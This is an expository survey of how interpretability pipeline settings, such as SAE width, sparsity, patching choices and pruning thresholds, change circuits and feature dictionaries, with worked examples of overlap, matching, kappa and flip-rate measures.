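# Sensitivity Analysis of Interpretability Pipelines: One-Factor Sweeps and Factorial Designs

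## Interpretability pipelines and the settings they leave open

An interpretability pipeline is the whole procedure for producing an explanation of a trained neural network, such as a list of features, a circuit or a heatmap. Every pipeline has settings that its user must choose, and theory gives no single right value for most of them. Sensitivity analysis means deliberately changing those settings and recording how much the explanation changes. Most of the evidence so far concerns language models.

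Suppose two analysts use the same software to find which internal connections a language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, uses for the Greater-Than task, in which a prompt mentions a year and the model must continue with a later one. The software replaces the signal on each connection with a substitute value, scores the connection by the effect, and combines the scores over many prompts. The first analyst substitutes an average value and sums the scores. The second substitutes the value from an altered prompt and takes the median. Both approaches are ordinary. The first analyst gets a circuit (a subgraph of the network's components and connections that supposedly produces the behaviour) with 28 connections, and the second gets one with 10. The first circuit gives a different answer from the full model on 19% of prompts and the second on 20%, so this test barely distinguishes them. But the circuits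 share only three connections, which gives a Jaccard overlap (the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either) of 0.086.

The analysts are invented, but both circuits come from a comparison of seven configurations in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026). *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that such circuits agree even on the main point. Mahale ran thousands of combinations of published settings on a smaller model, GPT-2 small. The two most common conclusions contradicted each other, with one placing the behaviour in the early layers and the other placing it in the late layers. The paper is a single-author preprint on one model and one task.

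### From activations to a list of features

At each layer, a language model holds a vector of numbers for every token of its input. These vectors are its activations, and single coordinates of them rarely mean anything to a human reader. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It has an encoder and a decoder:

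$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation, with $d$ entries, and $z$ has $n$ entries, one per feature. The function $\sigma$ sets most of those entries to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one feature contributes to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, write in a form general enough to show most of the settings at once (with squared weights, one of their two options):

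$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,S(z) + \lambda_w\left(\|W_{\text{enc}}\|_2^2 + \|W_{\text{dec}}\|_2^2\right)$$

The first term is reconstruction error. The second penalises inputs that activate many features, and $\lambda$ is the penalty coefficient. The third is weight decay, which pulls the SAE's weights towards zero. The width $n$ is the number of features in the dictionary, and it sets the shape of the matrices rather than appearing as a term in the loss. The sparsity level, or L0, is the number of features active per input, and how the user controls it depends on the SAE variant.

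In the older variant, $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and $S(z)$ is the L1 norm, the sum of the entries of $z$. A larger $\lambda$ gives a lower L0, but users have to tune $\lambda$ because they don't know in advance which L0 it will give. The L1 norm also penalises the size of activations as well as their number, which biases their values towards zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoid both problems with TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest entries and zeroes the rest. This removes the penalty from the loss and sets L0 to $k$.

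JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, introduced for SAEs, gives each feature its own learned threshold $\theta_i$. An entry below the threshold becomes zero and an entry above it passes unchanged. The penalty is then $\lambda$ times L0 itself. A count does not change when a threshold moves by a hair, so it supplies no gradient, and training has to use an approximate one computed from entries that fall within a small window around the threshold. The width of that window is one more setting. (Rajamanoharan and colleagues swept it and settled on 0.001.)

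Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that all these functions either leave an entry unchanged or set it to zero, so the variants differ in how they select the entries to keep. They also prove, under idealised assumptions, that a sufficiently wide dictionary can reach zero loss in many ways, some of which recover none of the true features. A low loss is therefore weak evidence that another analyst's SAE contains the same features.

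The nominal width can also overstate how many features are in use. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens, and without countermeasures up to 90% of their features died. In Jedryszek and Crook's TopK SAEs on the small model Pythia-70M, with $k$ = 40, weight decay (a penalty on squared weights) cut the number of live features from 16,384 to 1,699. The penalty effectively acts only on the encoder, because these SAEs fix every decoder column at length one. *SplInterp* (2025) reports that weight decay barely changed the final test loss of ReLU and TopK SAEs. The two findings are compatible because the loss measures how well the dictionary reconstructs activations, not which features it uses.

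After training, one language model typically labels each feature by writing a description based on texts that activate it, and a second model tests the description by trying to predict the feature's activations from it. Many users skip the training and download ready-made SAEs, which limits them to the settings the supplier chose to offer. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) describes the options in the Gemma Scope 2 suite for the Gemma 3 models as including widths of about 16,000 and 262,000 and a small, medium or large target for L0.

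### From prompts to a circuit

Circuit discovery treats the model as a graph and tries to find the few edges that matter for one task. The nodes are usually attention heads (which move information between tokens) and MLPs (which transform it at each token), and an edge runs from each node to every later node that receives its output. Mahale counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small.

The standard example is indirect object identification. A clean prompt reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", and the model should continue with "Mary". The corrupted prompt is the same sentence with three unrelated names, so no name is the right answer. The analyst also picks a metric $L$, commonly the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John".

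Activation patching scores an edge directly. The analyst runs the model on the clean prompt, overwrites the signal on that edge with the signal from the corrupted run, and records the change in $L$. This takes a separate run for every edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replace the experiment with a linear estimate:

$$\Delta_e L = (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}$$

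The method scores all the edges with two forward passes and one backward pass, but the scores are less accurate. On a small model that completes Python docstrings, they correlated only weakly with the exact scores ($R^2$ = 0.27). Across three tasks, though, the method still matched circuits that humans had found by hand better than the slower method did. A later refinement averages the gradient over several points between the clean and the corrupted run, and the user chooses the number of points.

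One pair of prompts gives little information about a task, so the analyst repeats the scoring over a dataset and combines the results, usually by averaging. The analyst then sets a cut-off, or pruning threshold, to decide which edges to keep. Syed and colleagues sort the edges by absolute score and keep the top $k$. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) describes an alternative, a binary search for the smallest set of edges that reaches a target value of the metric. Both methods keep the last edge inside the cut-off and drop the next one, however close their scores. Méloux and colleagues therefore warn that this step can turn small fluctuations in the scores into large differences between circuits.

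A circuit also needs a test. Usually the analyst disables everything outside it and checks whether the model still behaves the same way, a property called faithfulness. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, count six choices in that step alone:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to disable nodes, edges or whole paths
- what value to substitute
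- at which token positions
- whether to destroy the clean signal or restore it to a corrupted run
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

They compared seven published works, and no two had made all six choices alike.

Attribution graphs combine the two pipelines. Their nodes are features from an auxiliary network similar to an SAE, and their edges estimate how strongly one feature drives another on a particular prompt. The analyst then prunes the graph until a person can read it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that most current circuit methods, including attribution graphs, explain how a model produces one specific token, and that behaviour spread over many tokens remains hard to summarise.

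Image heatmaps, an older and simpler method, show how much each pixel influences a classifier's output. They can be made, for instance, by covering one patch of the image at a time and measuring how far the classifier's score falls. The patch size and the covering colour are both settings, and changing either can alter the heatmap.

### Three operations that share the name pruning

Circuit pruning is the cut-off just described: it removes edges or nodes from the explanation and leaves the studied model alone.

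Feature discarding removes entries from an SAE's dictionary or from the list an analyst examines. Jedryszek and Crook sampled 300 live features from their weight-decayed SAE and kept the 185 for which they could obtain a valid description. They also cite Martin-Linares and Ling, who repeatedly retrained an SAE, carried forward only the features that contributed most to the model's predictions, and ended with a core of 197 features out of about 65,000.

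Weight pruning sets some of the studied model's weights to zero before the interpretability analysis begins, usually to make the model smaller or faster. Syed and colleagues note that circuit discovery has a different goal, and that the techniques they studied slow the model down. Weight pruning matters for sensitivity analysis because it changes the model being studied. The explanation may then change because the model works differently, even if the pipeline is stable.

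### Routine settings and changes of question

Some settings should make no difference to the answer because they have nothing to do with the question. For example, an explanation of how a model picks out the indirect object should not depend on the number of points in a gradient average or the random seed used to initialise an SAE. If it does, it is less informative about the model than it looks.

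Other choices change what is being explained, and the choice of corrupted prompt is the clearest case. Substituting a value from a corrupted prompt deletes only the information that differs between the two prompts. If the corrupted prompt swaps the names but keeps the sentence, the circuit will include the parts of the model that track names but not the parts that handle grammar, because the substitution doesn't disturb them. If it also scrambles the sentence, some of the grammar parts should appear in the circuit. Two circuits found with different corrupted prompts can therefore differ and both be correct. Miller and colleagues conclude that the task a circuit must perform depends on how the experimenter disables the rest of the model.

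Some important cases are disputed. Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the model's input vectors, and the circuits changed with the strength of the noise. They grant that changing the strength changes the question, from which components respond to small disturbances to which respond to large ones. But they also count the result as a failure of robustness, since practitioners might hope that a circuit survives reasonable changes in strength. Both readings seem fair, and which one applies depends on what the analyst originally claimed.

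SAE width is a harder case. A wider dictionary often splits one feature into several narrower ones, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) observes that researchers have no principled basis for preferring one decomposition over another. It recommends judging them by their usefulness for a given purpose. On that view, changing the width changes the question being asked. But an analyst who presents a list as *the* features of a model is treating width as a routine setting, and should give some evidence that the list holds at other widths.

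The same dispute affects how to read Mahale's result. His combinations vary the corrupted prompts and the method of disabling components as well as more routine settings, so on Miller and colleagues' argument, some of the contradictory conclusions are answers to different questions. Mahale would presumably reply that the conclusion, as stated, does not include these choices. A regulator who reads that the early layers produce a behaviour cannot tell which comparison the author had in mind. That seems right, and it suggests a workable rule that a choice counts as part of the question only if the stated explanation names it.

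Even then, someone must decide which values are reasonable. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) describes this as a persistent difficulty for all research of this type, because authors can justify their list of reasonable options after seeing the results. To guard against this, Mahale took every option from a published implementation and registered the plan before the main run.

### The vocabulary of designs

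A *factor* is a setting that a study varies, and its *levels* are the values it takes in that study. The *response* is the quantity measured in each run, such as the overlap between that run's explanation and a reference explanation. The next section covers the choice of measure.

A *seed* is the number that fixes a run's random choices, and studies differ in which choices those are. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) train SAEs repeatedly on identical data and settings, changing only the training seed. In Mahale's study, the seed determines which prompts are sampled. A finding that "seeds matter little" would therefore mean that retraining has little effect in the first study and that resampling the prompts has little effect in the second.

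A *one-factor sweep* changes one setting at a time and holds the others at a baseline. A *full factorial design* runs every combination of the chosen levels of all factors. For example, three SAE widths and three sparsity levels form a three-by-three grid of combinations. The full factorial design runs all nine. Two one-factor sweeps through the central cell cover only the middle row and middle column, which takes five runs and leaves out the four corners.

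Much published work varies one setting at a time around a baseline. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), a study of feature labels across languages and scripts, fixed width at 16,384 and L0 between 10 and 20, then varied width and L0 in separate checks and found its main result robust to both. Ready-made SAEs sometimes don't allow even this. For two of the models in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the released SAEs have either width 32K with L0 of 50 or width 128K with L0 of 100. Because width and L0 change together, comparing these SAEs can't separate the effect of width from that of sparsity.

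The corners matter because of *interaction*, where the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. In Jedryszek and Crook's experiments on images of handwritten digits, a penalty on squared weights raised the share of live features that recurred across seeds from 0% to 2.9% under one training recipe and from 1.7% to 22.5% under another. Sweeping the penalty under only the first recipe would have made it look nearly useless.

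The circuits of the two analysts at the start are also at opposite corners, because they differ in both the substitute value and the way of combining scores. Méloux and colleagues filled one of the remaining corners, using values from altered prompts and summed scores. The resulting circuit has 16 connections and an overlap of 0.571 with the 28-connection circuit, which is the overlap if all 16 lie inside it. So changing the substitute value by itself only removed connections, and most of the disagreement appeared when the median replaced the sum. Their comparison has no circuit for the fourth corner, the median with average values, so it cannot show whether the median would have changed the circuit as much there.

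## Measuring whether an explanation persists

The overlaps of 0.086 and 0.571 between those circuits come from comparing them edge by edge, but two circuits with few edges in common could still succeed and fail on the same prompts. Similarly, two SAEs with different features could cover the same subspace of activation space, and two analysts could report the same conclusion from quite different findings. Researchers therefore have to state whether they measured the persistence of parts, function, a subspace or a stated conclusion, because any of these can persist while the others change.

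### Shared edges

For two circuits $A$ and $B$, the Jaccard overlap is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose two circuits have 200 edges each and share 16. Their union has 200 + 200 − 16 = 384 edges, so the overlap is 16/384, or about 0.04, which is also the overlap of the median pair of circuits in Mahale's study. The share of each circuit that reappears in the other is higher, at 16/200 or 8%, because the union is nearly twice the size of either circuit.

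To judge whether 0.04 is low, the analyst needs a chance baseline, the value that random circuits of the same size would reach. If both circuits are random sets of $k$ edges from a graph with $|E|$ edges, each edge of $A$ has probability $k/|E|$ of also lying in $B$. The expected number of shared edges is therefore $k^2/|E|$, and the overlap is approximately

$$J_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{k^2/|E|}{2k - k^2/|E|} = \frac{k}{2|E|-k}$$

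For $k$ = 200 and the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, this gives a chance overlap of 0.003, or about one shared edge. The two circuits overlap more than 13 times as much as that, but Mahale comments that beating the baseline at this scale is weak evidence. A useful comparison needs a stronger baseline, because two methods that both favoured edges with large signals would overlap more than uniform random draws, whatever the task.

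A better baseline keeps the search the same and removes only the information that should matter. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) does this for SAEs on a model that predicts hospital mortality. It counts a matched pair of features from two seeds as reproduced if they share at least two of three decoder variables. By this criterion, 77% of pairs were reproduced, compared with 1.2% for a baseline that ran the same search with the same number of candidates per feature but drew the candidates at random.

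The Jaccard overlap also gives an edge that carries most of the effect the same weight as one that barely passed the pruning threshold. Replacing an edge with a neighbour that carries the same information lowers the overlap as much as replacing it with an unrelated edge.

### Shared features

Two independently trained SAEs never contain exactly the same feature, so set overlap needs a rule for when two features are close enough. The usual comparison is the cosine similarity between their decoder columns, the directions they add to the reconstruction:

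$$\cos(a_i, b_j) = \frac{a_i^{\top} b_j}{\|a_i\|\,\|b_j\|}$$

A common threshold is 0.7, which allows an angle of about 46 degrees. The analyst must then decide which features to compare with which. Suppose SAEs $A$ and $B$ have three features each, with these similarities:

| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $b_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| $a_2$ | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| $a_3$ | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

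The best-match rule compares each feature of $A$ with its closest feature in $B$, and several features can share the same match. All three features of $A$ are closest to $b_1$, with similarities above 0.7, so the score is 3 out of 3. Starting from $B$ instead gives 2 out of 3, because no feature of $A$ is close to $b_3$.

The mutual-nearest-neighbour rule accepts a pair only if each feature is the other's closest. Only the pair $(a_1, b_1)$ qualifies, so the score is 1 out of 3.

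Hungarian matching, which takes its name from the algorithm that computes it, pairs the features one to one so as to maximise the total similarity:

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_i \cos(a_i, b_{\pi(i)})$$

Here the rule pairs $a_1$ with $b_2$, $a_2$ with $b_1$ and $a_3$ with $b_3$, for a total of 1.87. Two of those pairs exceed 0.7, so the score is 2 out of 3. The rule separates the closest pair in the table because $a_2$ has no other good match. The same two dictionaries therefore score 100%, 67% or 33%, depending on the matching rule.

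Best matching and Hungarian matching often differ less on real dictionaries. When Gerasimov and colleagues replaced best matching with Hungarian matching on their GPT-2 SAEs, the two sets of matched features had an overlap of 0.978. They prefer best matching because it takes much less computation and gives each feature its own score, which they use to estimate how often a feature reappears across seeds.

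The choice of measure can still change how methods rank. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports two consistency scores for five kinds of SAE on DINOv2, an image model. At one width and sparsity level, MP-SAE came second on one score (0.87) and fourth on the other (0.69), while TopK came first on both. The MP-SAE dictionaries had about 352 duplicated features and the TopK dictionaries about 3. Matching rules differ most in how they treat duplicates, which may explain MP-SAE's drop.

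A weakness of Hungarian matching is that it gives every feature a partner, even if no good one exists. In the table, it pairs $a_3$ with $b_3$ at a similarity of 0.30. Jedryszek and Crook therefore run the matching twice, once on encoder directions and once on decoder directions, and count a feature as shared only if both matchings select the same partner and both similarities exceed 0.7. The threshold is still needed because, as Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, two matchings can agree on a partner that was merely the best available.

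Jedryszek and Crook also take the absolute value of the cosine, so two features that point in opposite directions count as a match. In an SAE whose activations cannot be negative, such features change the reconstruction in opposite ways, so signed cosines seem safer.

Comparing directions also doesn't show when features fire, because two features with nearly the same decoder column can have different encoders and so activate on different inputs. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) checks for this by matching features by direction and then measuring the Jaccard overlap between their activation patterns.

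### Averages and denominators

Some studies report the mean of the best-match similarities instead of the share above a threshold. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) compares SAEs of different widths on a model of chemical structures. In the deeper layers, the mean similarity was about 0.90, but only 55–65% of the smaller dictionary's features had a counterpart with similarity above 0.9, so a reader who saw only the mean would probably expect a more complete match.

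The mean also depends on the direction of comparison. In the three-by-three table, it is 0.83 from $A$ to $B$ and 0.64 from $B$ to $A$. The score in *Group-SAE* (2024) averages over the features of the baseline SAE, each compared with its closest feature in the other SAE. Jedryszek and Crook average the two directions.

The choice of denominator matters even more when the dictionaries have different widths. Suppose a dictionary of 1,000 features and one of 4,000 have 800 features in common. That is 80% of the smaller dictionary and 20% of the larger, and the Jaccard overlap is 800/4,200, or 0.19. The first figure suits the question of whether widening the dictionary loses features, and the second suits the question of how much of the wider dictionary a narrow one would have found. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) notes that researchers commonly use a larger learned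 dictionary as a stand-in for the true features, which are unknown for a language model. A high score against such a stand-in shows only that the small dictionary's features also appear in the large one.

Dead features cause the same problem even when SAEs have equal nominal width. If 500 of the 1,699 live features in Jedryszek and Crook's weight-decayed SAE had recurred in another run, the reproducible share would have been 3% when divided by nominal width and 29% when divided by the number of live features.

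### Similarity by chance

A mean best-match similarity of 0.3 can be pure chance. The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions is usually within a few multiples of $1/\sqrt{d}$ from zero. But the best-match rule takes the largest of $n$ such cosines, and for random dictionaries this comes to roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{d}}$$

(the true value is slightly lower). For 16,384 features in 768 dimensions the formula gives 0.16, and it rises as $d$ falls.

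In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu derives the baseline more exactly, to within 0.03% of simulated values. Liu then tracks SAEs as they train on a small transformer ($d$ = 128) that performs an algorithmic task. Reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20, but the similarity between TopK SAEs from different seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and settled at 0.73, or 2.44 times chance. Stopping training when the loss levelled off would have produced an SAE with good reconstruction but a largely arbitrary dictionary.

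*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (ICML 2026) describes the same pattern when compute is limited and the SAE trains on stored activations. Reconstruction can look converged while decoder similarity is still within 1.5% of the random-dictionary baseline. Longer training raises the similarity, but agreement in activations and function lags behind. The paper recommends reporting reconstruction with baseline-adjusted matching, activation agreement on held-out data, and a check against known features or a downstream task. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) also want consistency across runs to be a standard measure alongside reconstruction.

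Ghosh and colleagues find a similar gap when they vary the amount of data and hold the number of training steps fixed. They compared SAEs trained on the model Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE that had seen 500 million tokens. At 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2% of features met their strict matching criterion. At 50 million tokens, 29% did. They also prove that the dictionaries must eventually agree as the data grows if the training objective has only one best dictionary and certain other conditions hold. Tang and colleagues' result that many dictionaries can reach zero loss suggests that the first condition may fail, in which case more data might not close the gap.

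Multiples of chance need some care. At $d$ = 128, Liu's baseline is 0.73/2.44, or about 0.30, so even identical dictionaries would score only 3.3 times chance. In the larger model Pythia-410M, Liu's SAEs reached 4.3 to 4.7 times chance, but with 1,024 dimensions the baseline is much lower and the maximum correspondingly higher. A fairer figure is the share of the possible improvement over chance,

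$$\frac{s - s_{\text{chance}}}{1 - s_{\text{chance}}}$$

which is about 0.61 for the small transformer.

Training procedure can also inflate similarity temporarily. When Liu reinitialised dead features during training, similarity jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10 but later fell below the level of runs without this step. Measuring only at epoch 10 would have made reproducibility look excellent.

Random directions are also a lenient baseline for real dictionaries, because activations are not spread evenly across directions. Two SAEs might agree just because both follow the directions in which the activations vary most. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) generates Gaussian data with the same covariance as the model's activations. SAEs trained on this data would show how much agreement the covariance alone produces.

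### What a certificate covers

A threshold turns a small change in similarity into a change of verdict. Tajfar and Tajfar (2026), in *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, ask when it is possible to prove that the verdict will not change. They work with synthetic data, so they know the true features. A dictionary $A$ recovers the true feature $v_i$ at threshold $t$ if its closest entry is similar enough:

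$$c_i(A) = \max_m |\cos(a_m, v_i)| \ge t$$

To compare $A$ with a second dictionary $A'$, they find the distance from each entry of either dictionary to the nearest entry of the other, after scaling all entries to length one and ignoring sign. The largest of these distances is $H(A,A')$. They prove that no feature's score can change by more than this:

$$|c_i(A) - c_i(A')| \le H(A,A')$$

If a feature's score exceeds the threshold by more than $H$, the second dictionary must recover it too. The paper also gives more refined certificates based on this idea, some of which use only the entries near the feature. It also bounds how much a smoothed version of feature dimensionality (roughly, how much of a dimension a feature has to itself) can change when a model's weights change by a given amount.

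The certificates were never wrong, but they did not help with the case that matters most here. Tajfar and Tajfar trained SAEs with 1,024 entries on data built from 384 true features, using three seeds. Between seeds, $H$ was about 1.2, close to its maximum of 1.41. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a bound of 1.2 rules out nothing. The more refined certificates also could not guarantee that any feature was recovered, whether between seeds or between two checkpoints of the same run. They worked only on dictionaries perturbed slightly by hand.

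In the same experiment, recovery depended heavily on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, each of the three fully trained SAEs recovered 97–98% of the true features. At 0.93, they recovered between 22% and 33%, and 55% of the features were recovered under at least one seed but not all three. The mean score was more stable, differing by at most 0.0054 between seeds, but it doesn't reflect these changes in individual features and so can't support a claim about a particular one.

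Applying these guarantees requires both dictionaries and the true features, so researchers can use them to check a change after the fact in a synthetic setting but not to predict what another seed will do in a language model. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. AI agents drafted and reviewed the proofs, and no human mathematician other than the authors has verified them.

### The same function

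Two circuits with different edges might still do the same job. A simple test is to run both on the same prompts and record which prompts each answers correctly. Per-example agreement, $p_o$, is the share of prompts on which both are right or both are wrong.

Agreement is easy to overrate. Take ten prompts, with one circuit right on prompts 1 to 8 and another right on prompts 3 to 10. Both have an accuracy of 80%. They agree on prompts 3 to 8, so $p_o$ = 0.6, which might pass for moderate agreement. But two unrelated circuits with this accuracy would both be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of prompts and both be wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, for an expected agreement $p_e$ of 0.68. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

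$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.60 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = -0.25$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than accuracy alone would produce. These two circuits have a kappa below 0 because they fail on different prompts.

Mahale's circuits show the same effect at scale, with agreement of 0.60 and a kappa of 0.015. In larger circuits, agreement rose as high as 0.92, but accuracy rose with it, and kappa did not exceed 0.05 at any circuit size. This is evidence against the idea that the pipeline kept finding interchangeable versions of one mechanism.

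Kappa carries little information when both circuits are nearly always right, because its value then depends on a few failures, and it is undefined if neither circuit ever fails. It also compares only whether each answer is right or wrong, so it can't detect when two circuits compute the same answers differently or give different wrong answers.

For SAEs, functional measures include reconstruction, the accuracy of a simple classifier built on the features, and the effect of editing a feature on the model's behaviour. These measures need a baseline as much as similarity does. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained SAEs with versions in which the feature directions or activation patterns keep random values. The random versions scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on classification, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. So if SAEs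 trained from two seeds both score about 0.72 on editing, their agreement is not evidence that they learned the same thing, or that either learned anything meaningful.

An explanation can also perform well even when its parts are wrong. The ICML version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, on synthetic data with known features, three of four SAE architectures recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

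Researchers who claim that function persists while parts change should vary the same factor when measuring each. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks that solve physics equations and finds a mean matched similarity of only about 0.35 between SAEs from different seeds. It reports that a measure of causal localisation is nonetheless stable, but it tests this across seeds of the *physics network*. The comparison would be stronger if it also measured localisation across the SAE seeds.

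### The same subspace

Features can also differ one by one while spanning the same region. Suppose the features of $A$ are three perpendicular directions $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and those of $B$ are

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2,2,-1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1,2,2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2,-1,2)$$

These features are also perpendicular to one another. No similarity between a feature in one dictionary and a feature in the other exceeds 2/3, so none match at a threshold of 0.7. Yet the two dictionaries can express exactly the same vectors as weighted sums of their features.

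To measure this, let $X_A$ and $X_B$ be matrices with the features as columns, and let $U_r$ hold the $r$ perpendicular directions that capture most of $X_A$. The share of $B$ that lies inside that subspace is

$$S_r = \frac{\|U_r^{\top} X_B\|_F^2}{\|X_B\|_F^2}$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. In the example $S_3$ = 1. A random subspace of $r$ dimensions captures about $r/d$ on average, so if the three directions sat in a space of 768 dimensions, chance would be 0.004.

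With large feature sets, the score expected by chance can be very high. A full dictionary of 16,384 features normally spans all 768 dimensions, so any two such dictionaries score 1. Gerasimov and colleagues apply a measure of this kind to the features that fail to recur across seeds. The effective dimension of these features is about 60% of the whole space, and a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% by chance.

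Most users of SAEs also want more than a shared subspace, because they label individual features and may plan to edit them. In the example, each feature of $B$ is a mixture of all three features of $A$, so a labeled feature of $A$ has no obvious counterpart in $B$.

### The same conclusion

Readers of an interpretability report usually see a statement, such as "the early layers produce this behaviour". Comparing these statements requires a fixed rule that turns each explanation into one of a limited set of conclusions. Mahale uses published code for this rather than a language model, which would add its own variability to that of the circuits.

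The flip rate is the probability that two different specifications of a pipeline yield different conclusions. If $n_c$ of the $N$ specifications yield conclusion $c$, then

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Suppose seven of ten specifications point to the early layers, two to the late layers and one to the middle layers. The sum is 7×6 + 2×1 + 1×0 = 44, and $N(N-1)$ = 90, so $F$ = 1 − 44/90 = 0.51. Although 70% of specifications support the same conclusion, two analysts who chose different specifications at random would disagree about half the time.

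The flip rate $F$ reaches 1 only if every specification yields a different conclusion. With $k$ possible conclusions, $F$ is highest when they are equally common, and for a large number of specifications $N$ that maximum is $1-1/k$. The maximum is 0.67 with three conclusions and 0.89 with nine, so a flip rate of 0.51 is closer to the maximum with three than with nine. When $N$ is small, the maximum is slightly higher, at $(1-1/k)\,N/(N-1)$. For example, ten specifications split evenly between two conclusions give 0.56 rather than 0.50.

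The wording of the conclusions can change $F$ without any change in the circuits. A conclusion as vague as "attention heads are involved" would almost never flip. Merging two conclusions into one can lower $F$ but never raise it, so researchers should fix their set of conclusions before seeing the results.

### Rankings that survive when levels move

Many conclusions are comparisons, and a comparison can hold even if the numbers behind it are unstable. For example, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied two weight-sparse transformers (language models with most weights forced to zero) and two ordinary dense ones. They set sampled nonzero weights to zero one at a time and, for each, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most. A labelling model then wrote short Python functions to describe those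 tokens.

To test a function, they removed the weight everywhere and restored it only where the function was true. The *recovery* is the share of lost performance that this brought back. The *inverse* is the share brought back by restoring the weight only where the function was false. The function's score is the smaller of recovery and one minus inverse. A weight counts as interpretable if its best function scores at least 0.75 and is true at no more than half of all positions. Under that limit, a function that was true at random positions would score at most about 0.5, well below the 0.75 threshold.

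With the default settings and repeated tests on new text, 15% and 10% of nonzero weights in the sparse models were interpretable, against 1.5% and 0.4% in the dense ones. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim then tried four labelling models. Stronger labelling models gave higher interpretability rates, with differences of up to about 30 percentage points, but the order of the four transformers was the same under all of them. The order also held at every score threshold they tried and for every number of candidate functions from 1 to 150. The claim that sparse models are more interpretable therefore looks robust to these settings, but anyone reporting a particular percentage has to name the labelling model that produced it.

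A ranking of four models is a fairly coarse result, since only 24 rankings are possible and the gaps were wide. It also doesn't show whether the same weights pass under each labelling model. Verdicts on individual weights can change. One weight, which helps determine when the model closes a quotation, scored −0.98 when the functions could use only the current token and 0.83 when they could also use up to eight previous tokens.

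For longer lists, Spearman's rank correlation gives a finer measure. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of item $i$ among $m$ items (with no ties), then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

The rank correlation between two orderings is 1 when they are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* reports 0.87 for the importance ranking of features when the dictionary stays fixed and only the part that selects features is retrained.

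### Matching size before comparing

All of these scores depend on how large the explanations are. Most directly, size limits the Jaccard overlap between two circuits, which cannot exceed the smaller circuit's size divided by the larger's. The two analysts' circuits had 10 and 28 connections, so their overlap could have been at most 0.36. Their actual overlap of 0.086 is low, but less so than a scale from 0 to 1 suggests. One-to-one matching between dictionaries has the same limit. If one dictionary has 16,000 features and the other has 262,000, the matching can cover at most 6% of the larger one.

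Larger explanations also overlap more by chance. In GPT-2 small, this baseline overlap is 0.003 for circuits of 200 edges and 0.18 for circuits of 10,000, so an observed overlap of 0.18 would be strong evidence of persistence for the smaller circuits but not for the larger ones.

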